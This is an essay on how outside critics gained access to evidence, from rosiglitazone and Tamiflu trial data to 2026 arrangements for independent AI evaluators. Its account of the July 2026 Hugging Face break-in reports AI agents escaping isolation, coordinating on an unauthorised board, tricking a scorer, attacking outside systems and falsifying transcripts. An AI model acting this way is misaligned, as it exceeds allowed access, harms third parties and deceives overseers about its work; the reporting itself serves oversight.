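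In May 2007 Nissen, one of the doctors who had questioned Vioxx, and the statistician Kathy Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. It was a meta-analysis, which combines many trials to detect an effect that no single one is large enough to show. They used 42 trials from FDA documents, journals and GSK's register. They found 35 of them through the register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

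Adding up the patients from all 42 trials would have wrongly made Avandia look slightly protective. Of the 15,560 people on Avandia, 86 had heart attacks, or 5.5 per 1,000, compared with 72 of the 12,283 in the comparison groups, or 5.9 per 1,000. But one long trial, in which many people had heart attacks, had put about twice as many patients in the comparison groups as on Avandia. This raised the combined heart attack rate in the comparison groups for a reason unrelated to the drug.

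Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial. They used a method named after Richard Peto, the Oxford statistician who worked with Doll on the study of British doctors. For each trial, the analyst works out how many of the heart attacks would have occurred in the Avandia group if the drug made no difference. Suppose that a trial gave Avandia to 200 people and a placebo to 100, and that three people had heart attacks. The expected number on Avandia is two. If all three were on Avandia, the trial adds an excess of one. The analyst adds up these differences and divides the total by the sum of the variances, which measure how much each count would vary by chance. The result is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio:

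ln(odds ratio) = Σ(observed − expected) ÷ Σ(variance)

Nissen and Wolski found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, meaning that the odds were 43% higher on Avandia than in the comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.98. There were 39 deaths from heart and circulatory disease on Avandia and 22 in the comparison groups, and the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74. That interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, so the data were still compatible with Avandia having no effect on these deaths.

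A 43% increase on a rate of 5.9 per 1,000 is between two and three extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients. That is a small added risk for one person, but millions of people were taking the drug.

Nissen and Wolski listed the weaknesses of their work. None of the trials was designed to study heart attacks, and most did not use a common definition of one. The two researchers had only summary data, so they could not tell when each heart attack had happened or whether the people who had one had also died. Reclassifying a few events could have changed the result. They asked GSK to give its patient-level data to an independent academic centre.

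According to *Rosiglitazone* (Nissen, 2013), GSK had already pooled its own trials in 2005 because the World Health Organization insisted. Nissen and Wolski later wrote that analyses by GSK, the FDA and most independent researchers had also shown an increased risk of heart attack. The company and the regulator could see the risk too, but the two outsiders published it in a leading medical journal, where doctors and Congress would notice it.

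### The restrictions on Avandia and their removal

In July 2007 a panel of FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed an increased risk, but nearly all of them wanted to keep Avandia on the market. The FDA put a prominent warning on the label, and American doctors quickly prescribed much less of it.

GSK responded with results from its RECORD trial. Internal documents quoted in *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010) show that executives decided to publish the results urgently, before the trial was over. One official suggested that if the independent committee in charge of the trial objected, it should be told that "a decision has been made—live with it". The committee agreed to publish. GSK's researchers wrote that their results contradicted Nissen and Wolski's, but the journal's editors made them remove or change the claim because the data did not support it.

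The final results appeared in 2009. Among 4,447 patients followed for an average of five and a half years, those on Avandia were no more likely than those on older drugs to die of heart disease or go to hospital with it. But there were too few heart attacks to say whether Avandia caused more of them (*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*). *Setting the RECORD Straight* (2010), a critique in an American medical journal, noted that only about 0.5% of patients a year had a heart attack, less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of a rival drug, which suggested that RECORD's staff had missed most of them. Missing heart attacks in both groups alike makes a real difference harder to detect.

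In June 2010 Nissen and Wolski published an update covering 56 trials, and again found more heart attacks but no increase in deaths from heart disease. On 23 September the European Medicines Agency (2010), the European Union's drug regulator, recommended taking Avandia off the market. The same day the FDA announced restrictions, and from 2011 American patients could get the drug only through a programme that used mail-order pharmacies.

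The FDA also required an independent re-examination of RECORD, in which researchers at Duke University found no significant difference in heart attacks, strokes and heart deaths taken together. Fewer patients on Avandia had died of any cause. More had suffered heart attacks, but the difference could have been chance (MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions*). The FDA removed most of the limits on prescribing in November 2013 and the rest in 2015. Nissen called the decision "regulatory hubris". His objection was reasonable, because the Duke team could correct heart attacks that RECORD's staff had misjudged but could do much less about any the staff had never recorded. Even after the limits were lifted, few doctors went back to prescribing the drug.

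### What the patient records added

In 2013 GSK set up a website where researchers could apply for patient-level data, as Nissen and Wolski had asked. Wallach and colleagues obtained the records of 21,156 people in 33 Avandia trials. Earlier analysts had used GSK's summaries for 29 of these trials. The patient records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29, and fewer deaths from heart disease in five.

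| Analysis | Data | Heart attacks, Avandia against other treatment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| RECORD, final report, 2009 | One trial, 4,447 patients | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| Nissen and Wolski's update, 2010 | Summaries of 56 trials | 1.28 | 1.02–1.63 |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | Patient records from 33 trials | 1.17 | 0.92–1.51 |
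| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | The same records plus summaries of 103 other trials | 1.09 | 0.88–1.35 |

(The RECORD figure is a hazard ratio, which compares rates over time, but readers can interpret it in much the same way.)

All the estimates are above 1, but they have mostly shrunk as researchers added data. They also depend on the method. On the same 33 sets of patient records, the Peto method gives 1.30 with an interval entirely above 1, and the method that Wallach and colleagues preferred gives 1.17 with an interval that includes 1. The estimates are uncertain partly because heart attacks were so rare. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, which covers a slightly different set of 54 Avandia trials, reports that 15 had no heart attacks, strokes or heart deaths and that another 21 had them in only one group. In two-thirds of the trials, a larger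 share of the comparison patients than of the Avandia patients dropped out. Staff may have had less time to record heart attacks in the patients who dropped out, which would make Avandia look worse than it was.

The evidence on heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, is much less disputed. In the patient records, the odds of heart failure were 54% higher on Avandia (interval 14% to 109%), and the FDA had been warning about it since 2001. The 2007 estimate for heart attacks was probably too high, and the true increase may be small or zero. Doctors still had little reason to risk prescribing Avandia, because by 2010 there were twelve kinds of drug that lowered blood sugar, and Nissen and Wolski could find no benefit unique to it.

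The dispute also changed how companies tested other drugs. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the upper end of the confidence interval for the relative risk of heart problems was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the agency could require another trial after approval. These expensive trials were meant only to rule out harm, but in 2015 one of them showed that a new class of diabetes drugs helped against heart failure (AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*). Although the FDA later decided that the alarm over Avandia had been overdone, it might never have demanded the trials without it.

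### Tamiflu

The question with Vioxx and Avandia was whether a drug caused harm, but with Tamiflu, made by the Swiss company Roche, it was whether the drug did enough good to justify what governments were spending on it. Britain spent about £424 million stockpiling Tamiflu for an influenza pandemic, and the United States spent more than $1 billion on Tamiflu and similar drugs. Governments bought it largely because they believed it would not only shorten a fever but also prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital.

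Much of the evidence for that belief came from a 2003 article, funded by Roche, that pooled ten trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence without drug company funding, had relied on the article. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to ask how Cochrane could trust eight trials that its reviewers had never seen.

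The reviewers, led by the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, could not answer him, so they asked for the data. Roche offered it on condition that they sign a secrecy agreement, but they refused. In December 2009 the BMJ (formerly the British Medical Journal) published a new version of the review without the eight trials, together with its own investigation. Roche then promised to release the full clinical study reports but sent only the first part of each. The BMJ published its correspondence with Roche online and kept asking for the rest. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency gave the reviewers some of its copies, after the European Union's ombudsman criticised it for withholding reports on other drugs. Roche released the remaining reports in 2013, more than three years after it promised them.

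Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, based their next review on study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no proven reduction in hospital admissions. Patients on Tamiflu reported pneumonia less often, but this effect disappeared in trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it. They were also more likely to have nausea and vomiting. Tamiflu lowered people's chances of developing influenza symptoms if they took it as a precaution.

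Researchers whose work Roche had funded through a scientific group replied in January 2015. They also had patient-level data, and they reported that among people infected with influenza, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about a day. They also found that it cut the share who needed antibiotics for chest infections from 8.7% to 4.9%, and the share admitted to hospital from 1.7% to 0.6%.

The two teams disagreed mainly about whether to count the roughly one third of trial participants who turned out not to have influenza. The industry-funded team left them out because a drug that attacks the influenza virus cannot be expected to help people without it. Jefferson's team included them because a doctor treating a feverish patient without a test cannot know whether the patient is infected. The team also argued that Tamiflu might weaken the antibody response that some trials used to confirm infection,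 in which case the infected people in the Tamiflu and placebo groups would no longer be comparable. The difference in hospital admissions rested on only about thirty cases.

*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 summary, reports general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms in healthy people by up to a day, but says no randomised trials could be pooled to show whether it prevents the most serious outcomes. In observational studies of severely ill patients, those who received Tamiflu were less likely to die, but doctors had chosen whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways. The summary still recommends, on that evidence, using the drug in hospitals and stockpiling it for a severe pandemic.

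The Cochrane reviewers showed that governments had spent large sums on a claim that few people outside Roche had been able to check. They did not prove that the stockpiles were a waste of money. Most of the trials had enrolled fairly healthy people with ordinary influenza, so even the complete reports could not show what Tamiflu would do in a severe pandemic.

### Trial registers and rules for releasing data

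Companies released most of this material only under pressure from someone who could harm them. Spitzer could sue, Merck's opponents could demand documents in court, and the BMJ could embarrass Roche every few months. The main exception was the 2001 analysis of Vioxx, which used documents that the FDA had chosen to publish. Those documents gave critics enough data to raise the alarm early, but nobody had to act on their warning.

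GSK's register was the first comprehensive one in the industry, according to *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004). Eli Lilly, an American rival, announced a similar one at about the same time. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals said they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start, to keep companies from hiding trials that went badly. In 2007, months after the Avandia analysis, Congress required companies to register most drug trials and to post summary results for approved drugs. Researchers still often post results late or not at all.

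Companies still share patient-level data mostly by choice. By 2020 the website that GSK had started held more than 1,500 trials from over a dozen companies. Applicants must state their question and planned analysis in advance, and they see only records that companies have anonymised. These conditions protect patients and discourage people from searching the data until something alarming turns up by chance. Companies also decide which trials to include.

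In October 2014, six months after the Cochrane review, the European Medicines Agency went further and adopted a policy of publishing the clinical study reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The first reports appeared online in 2016, and anyone could read them without giving a reason. Companies may ask the agency to black out commercial secrets, and the policy does not cover patient-level data. It also excludes applications made before 2015, which leaves out most of the medicines people already take. The agency stopped publishing new reports in 2018, when Britain's departure from the European Union forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed with Covid-19 medicines in 2020 and added other new medicines in 2023.

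## Outside critics of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can test a chatbot once a company has released it, whereas the critics of Avandia and Tamiflu had to fight for the trial data. But frontier developers also use their most capable models internally, often before releasing them, and never release some of them. Outsiders can study these models only if the company gives them access. The best-documented AI incident so far, the July 2026 break-in at the software company Hugging Face, involved such a model.

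### Who the outsiders are

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, including some leading AI researchers, but no developer paused.

Academics mostly study AI systems that are available to the public. In 2023 Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues showed that adding odd strings of characters to a request could get ChatGPT and rival chatbots to answer questions they normally refused. They told the companies before publishing. The next year Kolter joined OpenAI's board.

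Independent testing groups try to find out what the most capable models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. Others include Apollo Research and Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes among those that had tested early versions of its o3 model.

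The companies set the terms of outside review. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make a model that it planned to let anyone download. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow, and METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for what it published.

Former employees know more than any of these groups, and some have given up money to speak freely. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people concerned about AI safety who had recently left the company by May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his shares so he could criticise OpenAI. Its leaving agreement had tied shares to a promise not to disparage the company, a requirement OpenAI dropped after reporters exposed it.

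Government testing institutes are only partly outsiders. Britain founded one in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Their staff do not work for the developers, but the institutes answer to governments that also want their AI industries to grow. They do not regulate developers and cannot order a company to hand over a model, so they need the company's permission, much as METR does.

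### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

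METR had just proposed that independent researchers should investigate the most serious incidents like this, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder). On 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before the report, people had thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

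Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. Their written reasoning showed that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while others refused. OpenAI's own figures support this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents were also trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not make.

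The investigators had far better access than Ford and Kendall had to the AEC's reactor data. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and they talked to nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out what this sample might miss, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and they revised the report substantially.

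The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. There was too much to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and admitted that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In Redwood's summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that the same model had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack.

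OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also left out some questions that METR had wanted such investigations to cover, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

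As a result, the most awkward fact about OpenAI's management came from the company itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI admitted that in late May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July had not understood the significance of what the team saw.

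OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the published version, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that the report noted any other removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000.

METR also reported a subtler pressure. It had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and this had affected decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Government advisers in the 1960s felt much the same pressure, but METR disclosed it to its readers.

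### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. It put risky work on more isolated computers with less access to the internet. It also began to require automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses software tools in training or testing. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI had used such monitoring before July, but not on the tests in question. It calculated that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

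The company also changed its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them.

The incident itself explains most of these changes. OpenAI attributed them both to the break-in and to the abilities of Astra, the model it was about to release. It had paused training before the outside report appeared, and the report's scope excluded remedies. The investigators may still have helped OpenAI understand what had happened, since they gave it private drafts during August. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, but it did not credit the investigators with any particular safeguard in its summary of the new ones.

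The investigators had more effect on what the public knew. OpenAI had described the message board at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026), but METR's count of 700 agents made the headlines. Over the following weeks, a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, resigned with a public warning about where AI was heading, and several executives began to talk about slowing down. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) lists the break-in among the causes of the resignation. It is impossible to say how much of the alarm came from the attack and how much from the detailed account of it, but a vaguer account would probably have caused less alarm.

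### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access inside the developer. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

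Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the idea. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. That could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check those. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the July incident supports its argument.

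Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged papers and the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

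Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators published, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have made concessions as the talks went on.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also signed up the AI business of the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but Accenture is also a commercial partner that helps clients use Anthropic's models. In both programmes the developer chooses its evaluators.

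OpenAI named four groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- Transluce, another research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
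- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

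OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms fell short of the September pledge. He also noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House agreement, without mentioning the pledge.

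Even so, outsiders made a good deal of progress in about a year. The table includes an exercise from early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which four developers let METR examine their best internal models.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for OpenAI, 2025 | The method and results of one set of experiments | OpenAI approved the text |
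| METR and four developers, early 2026 | The best internal models and private information about their use | Each developer approved which private facts came out |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | OpenAI could remove private information, and METR could report whether that mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
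| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

By late November the Anthropic arrangement had produced the most results, while OpenAI's assessors were only starting. Early that month METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that the assessment had led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

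All these arrangements depend on contracts the developers chose to sign. In most places, a developer that stopped renewing them would owe the public only an explanation.

### Employees who spoke up

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. By early October the number had reached 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed the letter. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes her guess that the signers made up 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier developers.

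The signatories work for the industry, so they are more like the Manhattan Project physicists of 1945 than outside critics. The letter may have helped prompt Amodei's essay two months later, which used the same phrase about pacing the frontier, but the break-in happened between the two.

At the start of October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that a manager had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. Korbak added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing any trade secrets (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). The three published a letter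 urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

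Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company needs to stop employees from giving away secrets, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others six weeks later, so it did not use the dismissals to end that work. But the dismissals affect other employees the same way whatever the true reason. Like the reactor critics of 1972, evaluators who work in a developer's offices depend on insiders who are willing to talk. OpenAI had reportedly fired two other safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks.

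### What the law gives outsiders

California's first law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Members of the public can report incidents too, but only the state's attorney general can take a company to court. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal officials or to someone inside the company with power to act, but not if they report it to an outside group like METR.

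New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year (Lawfare). Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits from 2028, and California adopted its own auditing laws in 2026.

Audits should tell officials much more than a company's own reports do. But only paid auditors and the state have the right to look inside the company. Citizens' groups cannot demand documents or question engineers under oath, which opponents of the Indian Point reactor were able to do, and nobody has a right like the one the Environmental Defense Fund used to challenge the government over DDT.

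The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, ask for source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal warning about a model. The panel is the closest any of these laws comes to giving outsiders an official role, but the Commission picks its members and decides whether to act on its warnings.

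State officials also have older powers, such as the power to sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the case reaches discovery, it could bring out internal documents that no evaluator's contract covers, as Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies brought out theirs.

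Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override the state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies. A 2025 budget bill included a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants one national standard, was preparing a bill, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Democrat Sam Liccardo would not co-sponsor it.

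The effect on outsiders would depend on what replaced the state rules. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Amodei has since written that they are not enough. He wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants a federal agency that can block a dangerous model, as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft (The Decoder). A national law that only cancelled the state ones would leave American outsiders with the companies' voluntary promises.

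### Dialogues on the Pugwash model

Some scientists have also revived the Cold War practice, used at Pugwash, of meeting privately and then publishing a statement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists.

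The Beijing statement of March 2024 compared the task to the scientific cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. It proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Governments and companies have since used similar language, but many other people were proposing such limits at the time, so the dialogues' influence is as hard to measure as Pugwash's was.

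The method also suits AI less well because private companies own most of the leading models. When a Pugwash scientist persuaded an official, that official worked for the government that owned the weapons. A participant who persuades an official in Washington about AI still needs that official to have some power over the developers.

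## Hearings, environmental review and public comment as openings for critics

A scientist at a private dialogue has influence only if an official decides to listen, but American law gives outsiders four ways to make a government agency answer them. They can intervene in a licensing hearing, comment on a proposed rule, sue over an environmental impact statement, or demand records and attend advisers' meetings. All four apply to agencies, so critics can use them against a company only when it needs something from the government.

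### How outsiders use the four procedures

In the 1970s a power company that wanted to build a reactor sent the Atomic Energy Commission a safety report and an environmental report. Agency staff and outside advisers reviewed the plans, and then a three-member licensing board held a public hearing. The company repeated much of this before it could run the plant, but the board had to hold a second hearing only if somebody objected, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978). Opponents who petitioned in time and showed a personal stake could call witnesses, question the company's and the agency's experts, and appeal, first within the agency and then to a federal court.

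Public comment is simpler. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues the final rule with a short explanation. It usually does not have to hold a hearing. A comment can also support a later lawsuit, since a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. But critics who point out an error must also show why it could change the result.

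The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires agencies to write environmental impact statements. An agency first circulates a draft. Critics can name a harm or an alternative that the draft leaves out, and if the final version still leaves it out, they can sue. A judge who agrees sends the decision back to the agency, as the courts did with DDT, and this may delay the project.

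Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. The agency may withhold military secrets, trade secrets and some internal advice. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter of their 1974 book, Primack and von Hippel complained that officials risked almost nothing by refusing. The law did not punish them, they said, and records lost much of their value while a lawsuit dragged on, as had happened with the Garwin report on the supersonic airliner.

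The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 opened many advisers' meetings to the public. Agencies have to announce the meetings, and the public can attend, submit statements and read the committee's papers unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. One of Ralph Nader's lawyers got parts of the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety committee meetings opened by threatening to sue. But the act did not seem to cover committees that the National Academies ran for the government, which made up nearly half of the government's scientific advisory system, so an agency that wanted privacy could take its question to one of them.

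### Calvert Cliffs, 1971

The AEC saw the new environmental law mainly as a threat to its schedule. In April 1970 it was reviewing 27 applications to build nuclear plants and 22 to run them. Its staff knew about reactors and radiation, not fisheries, and its leaders believed that nuclear plants did less damage than coal. Walker concludes that fear of delay decided the matter. The AEC's lawyers warned that a court would probably find its early proposals too weak, and the commissioners strengthened them somewhat. The rules they published in December 1970 still limited environmental review in several ways:

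- The company and the AEC's staff had to write environmental statements, but a licensing board did not have to consider them unless somebody raised an objection.
- Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation in a hearing announced before 4 March 1971.
- The AEC would accept other agencies' environmental standards without judging them. A state's certificate would settle any question about hot water.
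- The AEC would not fully review a plant under construction until its owner applied for an operating licence.

The test case concerned two reactors that the Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was building at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In 1969 seven scientists from Johns Hopkins University had objected that warm water and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, might harm the bay. The AEC said that heat was outside its authority, and the licensing board was not convinced about tritium. Two later studies, one by a commission appointed by the governor and one by the Maryland Academy of Sciences, found that the reactors would probably not do serious damage.

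In June 1970 the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and a local coalition asked the AEC to apply the new law to Calvert Cliffs at once. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, was 32 and had little experience with environmental cases. He had advised them to start with a petition because a major lawsuit could be extremely expensive. When the AEC put them off, they sued, and soon challenged the December rules as well.

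On 23 July 1971, critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) won on every point in the D.C. Circuit case *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n*. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The court held that the AEC had to investigate environmental effects itself at every important stage, even if nobody objected. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs, and could demand more than other agencies' standards required. It could no longer cite the risk of power shortages to delay environmental review. For plants under construction, the judges told the AEC to seriously consider pausing work while changes were still possible.

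Wright described the law's environmental goals as flexible but its procedures as strict. The AEC could still approve a plant that would harm the environment, as long as it properly considered that harm first. The court did not rule that Calvert Cliffs was dangerous or that the AEC had to refuse it a licence. The focus on procedure helped the critics, because they did not have to prove the harm that the two Maryland studies had cast doubt on.

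The ruling affected sixty licensing cases covering 83 reactors. The AEC's director of regulation hoped to limit the delays to six months if he could hire sixty more specialists, while others expected licensing to stop for up to a year. The AEC decided not to appeal and rewrote its rules within six weeks. Its staff now had to compare the costs and benefits of each plant and estimate the environmental effects of possible accidents. But the AEC excluded the worst accidents, those beyond what a plant's designers had planned for, because it considered them too unlikely.

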